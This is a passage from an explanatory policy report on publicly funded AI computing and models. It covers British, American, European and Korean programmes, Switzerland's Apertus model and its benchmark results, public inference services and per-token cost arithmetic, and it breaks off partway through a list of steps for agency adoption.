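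The next machines have taken longer to arrive than Isambard-AI did. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised in *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) to raise public computing capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring. The new machine, Zenith, entered service in August, at first only for early users. It has 576 chips from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, and AIRR gets 256 of them. Dawn has 1,024 older chips from Intel. A GPU-hour on Dawn provides much less computing than one on Zenith, so totals of GPU-hours across different machines can mislead. EPCC (2026), the national supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, was still choosing a supplier for a general-purpose national machine in the autumn of 2026 and expects to open the service in early 2028.

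### The American pilot

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Congress had not set aside the $2.6 billion that a federal task force wanted for the full programme, so the NSF combined federal agencies' existing resources with donations from companies.

NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* announced $30 million in contributions over two years, including $24 million in computing time, according to FedScoop. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) pledged $20 million in cloud credits and access to AI models. The NSF later announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had given one million hours on H100 chips, an amount Isambard-AI could supply in about eight days. Some donors tied their gifts to specific uses, which gives them a say in what researchers study.

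The NSF counts more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners since the launch. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026) gives a total of about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The pilot has reached many people, but these totals give little information about how much computing anyone received or what they did with it, because a class that used a few dollars of credit and a laboratory that trained a large model each count once.

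In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a single website where researchers can find and request resources. They will also coordinate the agencies and companies that supply the computing, train users, and turn the pilot into a permanent service.

The award comes to $7 million a year. The task force's plan would have cost about $430 million a year, but that included computing, while the award pays mainly for organisation and support. An operations centre makes NAIRR easier to use but does not give it a budget for computing. Someone still has to provide the chips, and Nvidia's original pledge covered only two years. In June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025) criticised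 Congress for not fully authorising or funding NAIRR or a similar programme at the Department of Energy.

More money has gone to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Company contributions total $2.4 billion, almost seventy times the NSF award. The department's laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so the mission starts with far more public hardware than NAIRR did. Its goals are narrower, set by the government's scientific and security priorities. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, told Bruch that the NAIRR operations centre would give the wider research community access to the computing and data it needs to contribute.

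### European and state programmes

The European Union has gone furthest in building a network. By October 2025, EuroHPC had selected 19 sites for "AI factories". Each combines access to a supercomputer with training and technical advice, and is open to start-ups and small companies as well as researchers. The advice matters because a small company may have no one who has used a supercomputer.

The EU also plans "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI. If the chips were only as fast as Meta's, a gigafactory could complete the Llama 3.1 training run in under two weeks. Of the projects described here, only the gigafactories would make a large training run feasible for a public programme. But private investors are supposed to share the cost and will expect to sell much of the computing time, so the amount left for public purposes will depend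 on the contracts.

American states have started on a smaller scale. New York's Empire AI pools money from the state, universities and philanthropists to run a shared computing centre in Buffalo for the state's universities and research institutes. It suits institutions that could each afford a few chips but not a large machine. California is still planning its public cloud, CalCompute. A 2025 law created a planning group, whose report is due by 1 January 2027, and left the funding to later budgets.

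### Who got the computing time?

Public computing power has so far served mostly researchers. Davies and Vipra concluded in early 2025 that most public compute programmes serve research communities rather than broader public needs, and the British and American figures since then fit that conclusion.

Britain's rules favour research. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in February 2026 that AIRR was free for public sector organisations as well as scientists and small companies (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). But every award has to support research or development, and in the routes described above it lasts a year at most. A hospital could therefore use AIRR to develop a program that summarises patient records, but could not use the same award to run it for its doctors every day, because the hours would run out and the account would close.

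Some projects are close to front-line healthcare. Prima Mente is working with 20 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run British hospitals, to study dementia through blood samples. A team at King's College London is building a system that explains its cancer diagnoses to pathologists, who can correct it. Both use sensitive patient data, and keeping that data on a British public machine was a large part of the appeal. NHS trusts will also work with the University of Cambridge on Zenith, according to King's College London's *AI Centre to harness newly-launched Supercomputer's power to drive AI healthcare innovation* (2026). But these are still research projects, and patients will benefit only if someone turns the results into approved products and pays to run them.

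The University of Bristol is preparing an inference service on Isambard-AI for a wide range of users. The service could remove one of the main obstacles for a hospital or council, but it would compete with research for the same chips unless the government buys more.

Access is uneven among researchers too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether NAIRR will reach people at poorer institutions, and whether they will know how to use it. Britain's small starter awards help with this, but its 2026 competition also judged applicants on their previous use of GPUs, which favours teams that already have access to them. According to Salmon, Technopolis found that AI-related research grew fastest in the arts and humanities, more than tripling in five years. Many researchers in these fields will never have used a supercomputer, so they may need teaching more than extra chips.

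The British rules also let the government pause projects to make room for "urgent national requirements". In principle, a health service or cyber agency could take over part of Isambard-AI in an emergency. But it would need a suitable model, its data and trained staff ready beforehand, and a research award does not pay to keep them on standby.

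## Can publicly built models keep up?

Britain has mostly lent its public computers to researchers for their own projects, while Switzerland used a large part of its national machine to train a language model called Apertus. Researchers at two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They published nearly everything about how they made it, including the tests it did badly on, so Apertus shows fairly clearly what a public institution can build.

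### How Switzerland made Apertus

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of the text was not in English. The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team decided which text it could use.

Website owners can post a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Many owners banned AI companies' programs only after those programs had copied their sites. The Swiss team checked the January 2025 files of the million largest English-language sites and the million largest others, and applied any ban to everything copied from that site since 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. The team treated a site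 as available if it could not find a file, so the rule honours bans without requiring owners' permission.

The team also excluded computer code without permissive licences and replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers. In nine languages, it removed the 5 percent of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

To stop Apertus from memorising its sources, the team left about one token in fifty unscored during training, whereas ordinary training scores the model's prediction of every token. It chose them so that the same tokens went unscored each time a passage appeared. A model that never learns to predict those tokens has trouble reproducing the passage. This largely prevented Apertus from reproducing book extracts that the team had planted in the data, even after it had trained on them 128 times, and had little effect on its other abilities.

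Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The main training run for the larger one used up to 4,096 chips and about 6 million GPU-hours, a fifth of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. The 6 million figure excludes crashes and slow starts. Now that the system is working, Hernández-Cano and colleagues think a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At the 94 pence per GPU-hour estimated above for Isambard-AI, which uses the same type of chip, the computing would cost about £8 million. Salaries, experiments and the smaller model would be extra.

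A newly trained model can only continue a piece of text, so the team then taught Apertus to answer questions and follow instructions. For controversial subjects, it wrote a charter of 11 principles, such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control, and asked 163 Swiss residents whether they agreed with them. Of the answers that took a side, 97 percent were in favour. But hardly anyone would object to a chatbot being accurate or polite, so the survey is little help in deciding how Apertus should handle a question that divides the Swiss.

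The team applied the charter by having Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed it. For ordinary subjects, the team used a scoring model based on Meta's Llama. Switzerland controlled the training data and the computer, but it still relied on companies' open-weight models to finish the model.

The public got the weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the code, and the scripts for rebuilding the dataset, under licences that allow commercial use.

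### How far behind was it?

The Swiss team compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download. This table shows some of the results, in percent. OLMo 2 is fully open like Apertus, while Llama 3.3 (from Meta) and Qwen2.5 (from Alibaba) are open-weight. All three were already available when Apertus came out.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
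| Common sense in 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |

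Apertus did best on the multilingual test of common sense, where its broad training data probably helped. On the other tests it trailed the open-weight models, usually by a lot. Llama even scored higher on knowledge of Switzerland. The Swiss AI Initiative's project website, *Apertus*, describes the model as "competitive with top open models" of its size, which is fair among fully open models but not if Llama and Qwen are included.

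Comparing Apertus with an older, smaller model gives a rough idea of the delay. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, has about a ninth as many weights as the large Apertus model. It still beat Apertus on HumanEval (86.7 percent), MATH (36.3 percent) and MMLU (72.4 percent), though it did worse on regional knowledge. In coding and mathematics, Apertus was therefore at least 14 months behind open-weight models when it came out.

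The gap to proprietary models was wider. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Apertus scored only slightly higher. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the test came out in November 2023. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month before Apertus, scored more than 85 percent on the test's most demanding subset. These scores come from different set-ups, but that could not explain such a large gap.

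Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* This is one engineer's judgement, but the GPQA results suggest that he did not overstate the gap, at least for difficult reasoning.

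Open-weight models from companies are much closer to the frontier. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders estimated that the best free models were only a few months behind the leaders. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the gap between Apertus and the frontier also separated Apertus from models that any government could download for free.

### Why Apertus fell short

Scarce computing power is only part of the explanation, since OLMo 2 beat Apertus on most English tests despite having less than half as many weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models, unlike the first Apertus, had gone through an extra stage of training, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. This stage is known to improve performance in mathematics and coding.

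The schedule also hurt the results. The 70-billion-parameter model improved on the 8-billion one by less than is usual in other model families. A related oddity appeared late in training, and the team's main explanation is that it had set the learning rate too low. The learning rate controls how much each batch of text changes the weights, and the team had no time to test more settings at full scale. Later the team tried a faster number format, which raised speed by 26 percent, but the model's errors jumped and the team had to switch back. A company that trains large models all the time can learn from such mistakes and try again within months, while the Swiss team had only one run.

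The data rules probably also reduce quality somewhat. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, told Swissinfo that truly open developers have to give up some data, which makes their models less capable. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy thinks the loss is slight. The loss is hard to measure because the missing 8 percent of English text may include some of the best writing on the web, and because companies also train on licensed and undisclosed material that a fully open project could not use.

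Companies like OpenAI also learn from their customers, getting feedback through their own products every day. In September 2026 the Apertus team announced a partnership with Proton, a Swiss company that sells private email and an AI assistant called Lumo. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), Proton's users can volunteer feedback to help improve Apertus.

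### Apertus in late 2026

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. They started from the original weights and trained the large model on another 2 trillion tokens and the small one on another 4 trillion, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Apertus can now work with images and audio, read inputs four times longer than before, and reason through a problem before answering. It cannot yet use outside tools while reasoning, which limits it on complicated jobs.

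Users of Apertus report uneven progress. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried the model in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It told Swissinfo that version 1.5 gives more useful answers, follows instructions better, and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. Liip also thinks the gap with commercial models has narrowed. But Apertus still lags at ensuring that sources support every part of an answer, which matters most to Liip. The agency has not used the model for any client. Artificialy says Apertus remains behind other open-weight models at agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out by itself over several steps.

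Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer can download a model many times without using it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. These numbers are small compared with a commercial chatbot's but respectable for a research project. The next full version is due in 2027.

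### Three routes to a public model

Switzerland trained its model, Apertus, from scratch, and Spain did the same with ALIA-40b, a 40-billion-weight model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that emphasises Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Control over the data and access to a national supercomputer do not guarantee a good model. In the Swiss tests, the Barcelona centre's smaller Salamandra 7B scored 28 percent on HumanEval, against 67 percent for the 8-billion-weight Apertus.

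The Allen Institute for AI also trains its OLMo models from scratch, with public and corporate support. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its work on open models, about half each. The institute's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, released that November, took around 1.4 million GPU-hours to train, less than a quarter of what the main Apertus run used. OLMo concentrates on English, which makes the task easier, and the institute's staff have had more practice from releasing successive versions.

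A cheaper route, which Singapore adopted early, is to train an open-weight model further. AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch in 2023. It based later versions on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, inheriting abilities that those companies had paid for. Apertus 1.5 gives a rough idea of the saving. Its large model was trained on 2 trillion new tokens, compared with 15 trillion in its original training. At the same compute per token, that would be about 800,000 GPU-hours, or £750,000 at the Isambard-AI rate. Adding one language to a model can take far less compute.

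An adapted model can be nearly as good as the one it started from, and better in the languages that matter locally. But the government cannot inspect the original model's training data, and it depends on a company to keep releasing new models. Singapore has since made one version of SEA-LION from Apertus. Teo said that AI Singapore chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model. Swiss public spending has therefore saved another government the cost of starting from scratch, a benefit that Apertus's test scores do not measure.

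Countries can also pool their money. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 European universities, research centres and companies, began work in 2025 on open models for all the EU's official languages. It has €37.4 million for three years, plus computing time on EuroHPC machines. Some evidence suggests that modest collaborations can work. EuroLLM, a separate European project, made a 22-billion-parameter model that averaged 53.0 percent on the Swiss team's coding and mathematics tests, compared with 54.4 percent for the large Apertus model, which has three times as many parameters.

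### A CERN for AI

More ambitious proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. CERN's member states share particle accelerators that none of them would build alone, and its scientists publish what they find. "CERN for AI" has meant several things. *Should the public sector build its own AI?*, an opinion piece in the Financial Times, lists it among schemes to provide computing for academic researchers, which would make it a larger version of what EuroHPC already does. Others want a laboratory that trains frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed one in 2025 and estimated its cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

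That is nearly a thousand times the OpenEuroLLM budget, and this route is the only one with a plausible chance of reaching the frontier. Even so, Anthropic raised roughly twice as much in its public offering alone. The partners in a joint laboratory would also have to agree on a site, a director and a policy on releasing its models before training anything.

The comparison with physics is weak because CERN has no companies racing it to discover particles and its accelerators stay useful for decades, whereas a shared AI laboratory would have to outbid companies for staff and replace its chips every few years. Member countries would also have reasons to keep discoveries to themselves, because AI has commercial and military value that particle physics mostly lacks. Pooling resources does solve the problem of scale for smaller countries, and it is the only way a country like Portugal or Finland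 could partly control a frontier model. But the proposals need governments to commit tens of billions before anyone knows whether a shared laboratory can keep up with companies.

### Would a public model be obsolete before it was finished?

If Nighohossian's prediction meant that a government model would trail the best commercial models on the day of its release, Apertus bears him out.

Nighohossian's explanation fits the Swiss case less well. He expected political fights and slow procurement, but the Swiss moved quickly. They applied website bans from January 2025 and released the finished model that September. They already had a national supercomputer, and university researchers ran the project, so parliament did not have to debate where to build a data centre. Apertus was behind because the team had less computing power, data and experience than the leading companies, and finishing a few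 months sooner would not have changed much. Even so, an American federal model could well face the delays he describes.

The objection also overlooks that a government can keep improving a model after building it. The Swiss team chose a training method that does not fix the end point in advance. It had planned to stop at 9 trillion tokens, went on to 15 trillion, and then continued from the same weights for version 1.5. Improving a public model this way can cost a fraction of what it cost to build, but the model would fall further behind every month if funding stopped. Apertus already takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power, and Lavrovsky admits that people disagree about whether it should.

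In the announcement of version 1.5 by CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss project, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The aim is to give organisations something trustworthy to build on. By that standard, a model is obsolete when nobody has a good reason to use it, so the question is which jobs it can do.

### Jobs that do not need a frontier model

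The canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office handles personal papers in many languages and does not want to send them to a foreign company. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the company Artificialy adapted the 8-billion-parameter version for the canton, so the job did not need the larger model. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus to other models for translation between Switzerland's national languages. This claim calls for some caution because the company earns money from such projects, although it could earn the same money with Llama or Qwen.

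Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs Apertus on local machines to prepare political news for its daily newsletter and to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament. A journalist can check the results before publishing. Sorting letters, drafting routine replies and transcribing speech are similar tasks. The standard for such work changes little from year to year, so a model that meets it today will still meet it after frontier models have improved.

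This is a good answer to the objection that public models become obsolete, but it does not show that the public should build the model. If a small model can translate a residence permit, a company's small open-weight model might do it too, and the Swiss tests show that such models are often better. The case for Apertus therefore depends on its language coverage, its traceable data, and the assurance that no company can stop its development. These advantages matter a great deal to a migration office or a medical researcher, but very little to an office that only needs help tidying meeting notes.

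Some jobs that sound easy also require a reliable model. Answering residents' questions about Zurich does not take exceptional ability, yet Liip still considers Apertus too unreliable for its clients. The doctor's one-page summary must also be reliable, because an invented allergy could harm the patient. Better software around the model would help prevent some errors. In one of Liip's tests, Apertus gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because the search system had not found the latest source.

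A model that is good enough for other work can fail against an opponent with a better one. To find flaws in a hospital's software, a model has to read large amounts of code, identify a possible weakness, test it, and revise its approach based on the result, often hundreds of times. This requires coding and agentic work, two of Apertus's weakest areas. *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that open models like Apertus could help defend against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals can exploit the same abilities. Criminals can also choose a stronger model. If the hospital uses Apertus and the attacker uses an open-weight model that is a year ahead, the attacker will probably find flaws that the hospital missed.

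The standard for this work rises whenever attackers get a better model, so a public model that is adequate in spring may not be by autumn. The same is true of detecting fraud by people who use AI to hide it. Testing the strongest AI systems for dangerous abilities is even harder to do with a public model, because testers need access to the systems themselves. For jobs like these, a government would have to pay for something close to a CERN for AI, or get its models from the companies that build the best ones.

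## How does a public model reach its users?

Anyone can download Apertus, but few people could use it. The weights of the larger version take up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can hold in memory, and they come without a program that a doctor or clerk could type into. For a clinic to use the model, someone has to put it on suitable servers and build an interface. They then have to fix security holes, watch for misuse, install new versions and pay for the computing for as long as the clinic uses the service.

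Research teams rarely run their models for the public. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues observe in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that a laboratory usually publishes its weights and paper, then moves on to the next project. Even the basic software may not be ready, as popular free programs for running models could not run Apertus until a few weeks before its release. Public supercomputers rarely serve models to users either, although Fraunhofer FIT's *Europe’s AI Booster* describes plans for a separate inference machine, called JARVIS, at Jülich in Germany.

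### The argument for public inference

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, the conference version of *If open source is to win, it must go public*, that public AI is needed because published weights are "inert" without the computing and software that put them to use. They compare open models to a library where the books are free but the catalogue is so vast that only people who can pay a private guide can find anything to read.

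Their second argument concerns post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. Companies keep much of this work private. When a programmer corrects a coding assistant such as Claude Code, the company that runs it can collect a detailed record of what went wrong. People who use open models produce similar evidence, but it is scattered across many servers, so the model's developers seldom see it. Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for inference and post-training as well as the original training.

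Commercial hosts already run open models, often cheaply, which is an obvious objection to public hosting. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can withdraw what they offer, citing Alibaba's decision to end free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. This example is fairly weak, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can usually move it to another host. The argument is stronger for models with few users. In January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads, while the fully open OLMo 3 7B had 170,000. A host that charges by the token has little reason to keep servers ready for a model that hardly anyone uses, and many public models have few users.

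### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Public AI Inference Utility opened on the day Apertus came out, to give public models the host they lacked. People can chat with the models on its website, and developers can connect their own programs to them. Joshua Tan, the lead author of *Position*, helped create it. According to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), the non-profit Metagov runs the Utility, and its funders include Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute. No government owns it, although public institutions supply its models and some of its computers.

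Donors provide the computing, among them Amazon's cloud division AWS, the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo, and public computing centres in Switzerland, Germany and Australia. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that software sends each question to a suitable server, whichever country it is in. This makes good use of donated machines, but a hospital could not send patient records through such a system without knowing where they would end up. The AWS servers in Zurich kept their data within Switzerland.

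For its first month, the Utility set aside more than 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters, equal to about 160 chips running all month, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). More than 15,000 people used the service in the first week, by Public AI's count. CUDO Compute's *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* reports that a single server with eight chips served over 20,000 users within weeks and handled 1,000 sessions at once. Jourdan and colleagues put later use at "thousands" of people a day. These figures come from the Utility and its suppliers. They do not separate people who tried Apertus once from people who rely on it, but they do show that a small team can run a public model for a sizeable audience.

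Whether it can keep doing so depends on money. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) says the Zurich servers needed about $124,000 in AWS credits for three months. Towards the end of that period, the team began using ordinary Intel processors, which can run smaller models cheaply. The Utility has also considered advertising and paid subscriptions. Metagov is trying a separate Inference Cooperative, whose members pay from $5 a month and each get $15 of credit. The cooperative expects to have to change its prices as usage grows.

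Donors can leave the Utility, so for now it has the same weakness that Tan and colleagues see in commercial hosting. It also does little to solve the feedback problem, because by default it does not use people's conversations for training. This protects their privacy but gives the Swiss team little to learn from.

### Three ways to deliver a service

A government that wants to reach more people, or to serve its own staff, can choose from several designs, which differ mainly in who runs the model.

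| Design | Example | Who runs the model | Who pays to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat service | South Korea's AI for All | Private companies chosen by the state | The companies, with state support |
| Government gateway | USAi in the United States | Commercial suppliers | The agencies that use it |
| An agency's own machines | A Portuguese experiment | The agency or a local partner | The agency |

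South Korea's AI for All is due to launch on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). It will offer everyone free chatbots, along with agents connected to government systems. The agents are meant to find public services that a person qualifies for, check the conditions and submit the application. Nam (2026) reports in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* that the science ministry chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, from six applicants.

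The Korean news report *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026) describes the programme's rules and quotes the officials in charge. The basic functions must be free and unlimited, but companies may charge for special features or show advertisements. Korean models must do at least half the work, and companies may use foreign models only where domestic ones perform poorly. The state sets these terms, but the companies run the service, hold the users' data and are responsible for leaks and errors.

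The government is lending the three groups 512 Nvidia B200 chips, roughly one for every 100,000 residents. An official told 안 that this was enough to build the services, because the companies are using existing models. It may not be enough to run them for the whole country. If each chip handled as many sessions as those in the Cudo server, 512 chips could serve 64,000 people at once. B200s are faster than the chips in that server, but an agent filling in a benefit application uses far more computing than a short chat.

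The companies can add their own chips, and the government plans to subsidise running costs from 2027. The TechRadar opinion piece *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* urges governments to focus on access and drop the promise of unlimited use. It has a point, because the state cannot predict how much a free, unlimited service will cost.

The Korean services will also have to attract users. Pickle, a private agent that books transport and telephones customer service lines, gained more than 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*. SK Telecom has an advantage because its existing assistant has over 10 million users. The official quoted above suggested that the government might replace companies whose services attract very few people. That would push companies to build popular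 services, but popularity is a poor measure of whether an agent gives correct advice about matters such as pensions.

### A gateway for American agencies

USAi serves government staff rather than the public. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, launched it in August 2025 to give staff access to several companies' models in one place. Employees can use a chat assistant, programmers can connect their own software to the models, and managers can see how people use them through a console. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) explains that agencies of any size can compare models before they buy.

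GSA negotiates contracts, tests models and gets security approval once for all agencies, which spares a small agency a process that can take months. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, calls this the "boring work" in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026.

USAi was free for its first year. In September 2026, GSA began charging agencies a platform fee and passing on the cost of their use. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's deal with OpenAI also switched to usage-based pricing that month. Agencies that had experimented for free now have to decide what the service is worth to them.

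The gateway makes it easier to change suppliers because staff can keep the same interface when the model changes. It does not give the government a backup model of its own, and GSA does not intend it to. Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, says in MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027* (2026) that USAi offers a baseline level of access and is not designed to compete directly with industry. But the same design could include a public model alongside the commercial ones. An office could then use the public model to translate confidential letters and a stronger commercial model to check software.

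### A Portuguese test on local machines

An agency that runs a model on its own machines has the most control over it but also has to do the most work. When Apertus 1.5 came out, the Utility's users could try it without installing anything. But the canton of Ticino, which uses an adapted version of Apertus, would have to adapt and test the new model before switching.

*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a local system could match a commercial one. The Portuguese government's website, gov.pt, describes more than 2,300 public services, from passport applications to pensions. Since January 2025 it has had a chatbot provided by a large technology company. The researchers, from the University of Lisbon, built a rival chatbot with help from the agency responsible for the website.

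They copied about 2,300 pages from the site and divided them into paragraphs. When someone asks a question, the system finds the page and section titles closest to it, and the model checks whether the question concerns public services. If it does, a search engine looks for relevant paragraphs by matching both words and meaning. The model then writes an answer from up to three of the pages found. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from current documents instead of from what it learned in training.

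The best version used Gervásio 70B, which the Lisbon group made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on more Portuguese text. The researchers compressed its weights to four bits each, so the model fits in about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The main test had 146 questions, each in a short version and a wordier one. The website had answers to all but 21 of them, such as how to get a refund for a tarot reading. Another AI model, the original Llama 3.3, scored how well each answer matched a reference answer, from 0 to 5. A separate test had 61 questions that a government chatbot should refuse, such as a request for a dirty joke.

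| System | Short questions (0–5) | Wordier questions (0–5) | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with search | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Official gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B without search | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Gervásio 8B with search | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The local system roughly matched the official one. Search helped a lot, but not enough to make the small model adequate, so an agency should be careful about assuming that the cheapest model will do. The local system's worst mistakes came from excessive caution. It gave no useful answer to 6 percent of the questions about public services because it wrongly classified them as off-topic.

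The differences between the top two systems are too small to show that either is better. Gervásio is also derived from the model that did the scoring, which could have favoured it. The bias is probably not large, since unrelated models from Alibaba and Mistral scored about as well as Llama on the short questions, despite being smaller. The researchers wrote the questions from the website's own text, which is a more serious limit. Real users misspell things, leave out details and ask follow-up questions, and the study did not measure whether they got what they needed. It also did not cover attacks on the system or the work of maintaining it for years.

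The service was slow under load. With ten Nvidia L40 chips split between two copies of the model, 100 simultaneous users typically waited 23 seconds for 100 tokens, a short paragraph. With 500 users, the typical wait was a minute. The 8-billion-weight model took one second with 100 users and nine seconds with 500, but its answers were much worse.

Despite the paper's title, Branco and colleagues give no price for the hardware, electricity or staff. They conclude from the modest equipment that the agencies concerned can afford the cost. That is plausible, but checking it requires a way to convert the cost of a server into a cost per answer.

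### What a million tokens costs

A server costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, so the cost of each token depends heavily on how much people use it:

**Dollars per million tokens = hourly server cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second at full load × share of capacity used)**

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour (5,000 × 3,600 seconds). At full load, the cost would be $1.11 per million tokens. If requests fill only 10 percent of its capacity, the server produces 1.8 million tokens for the same $20, or about $11 per million. At 60 percent, the cost falls to $1.85 per million.

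The $20 figure is realistic, since the Utility's AWS credits come to about $19 an hour for each eight-chip server if all three servers ran nonstop. The team reports keeping the chips 70 to 80 percent busy, partly by processing requests in batches.

The Portuguese load test also allows a rough cost estimate. When 500 users each wait a minute for 100 tokens, the system is producing about 800 tokens a second. Assuming the server costs $10 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $3.50 at full load and $35 at 10 percent load. At 10 percent load, a 300-token answer would cost about one cent. These costs would be higher if the load test left out the time needed to process the retrieved pages. The server would cost $87,600 a year, and the engineers who maintain it could easily cost more. The claim that such services are affordable is therefore fairly well supported for the hardware, at least at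 this scale.

The formula also shows why agencies should pool their demand. If six agencies each run a server that costs $20 an hour and use 10 percent of its capacity, they spend $120 an hour in total. If they shared one server, they would use 60 percent of its capacity and spend $20 an hour. They would also need only one team to install updates and monitor the service.

Six agencies in one country will not spread their use of a shared server as evenly, because their staff tend to work at the same times. A server used only during a 40-hour working week can average at most 24 percent of its capacity over the full week. Overnight jobs, such as translating archives, can use some of the idle time. A shared service also needs spare capacity for busy mornings and emergencies, and some agencies may not be allowed to send their records to a shared machine.

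Pooling does not require public ownership, because commercial hosts also combine demand from many customers. An agency that pays by the token does not have to fill a server. If a host charged $3 per million tokens, the $20 server would be cheaper only when it was more than 37 percent busy, excluding staff costs. Prices may also change. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that, if current trends continue, a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

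An agency with little demand should therefore usually rent, unless it holds data that it cannot send to a company or runs a service that must continue if a supplier withdraws. Agencies with those needs could share publicly controlled servers behind a gateway like USAi, so that none has to run its own mostly idle machine.

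## How quickly can public institutions adopt new AI?

A gateway like USAi puts new models within reach of an agency's staff, but the agency can still take months or years to use one for anything important. Suppose a US veterans' hospital wants a newly released model to write its one-page patient summaries. It has to get through seven steps:

1. Legal authority. The law and White House policy have to allow this use of AI.
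2. Budget. The agency needs money for the model, and for the staff and equipment that go with it.
3. Procurement. Officials have to sign a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for almost everything that civilian and military agencies buy.
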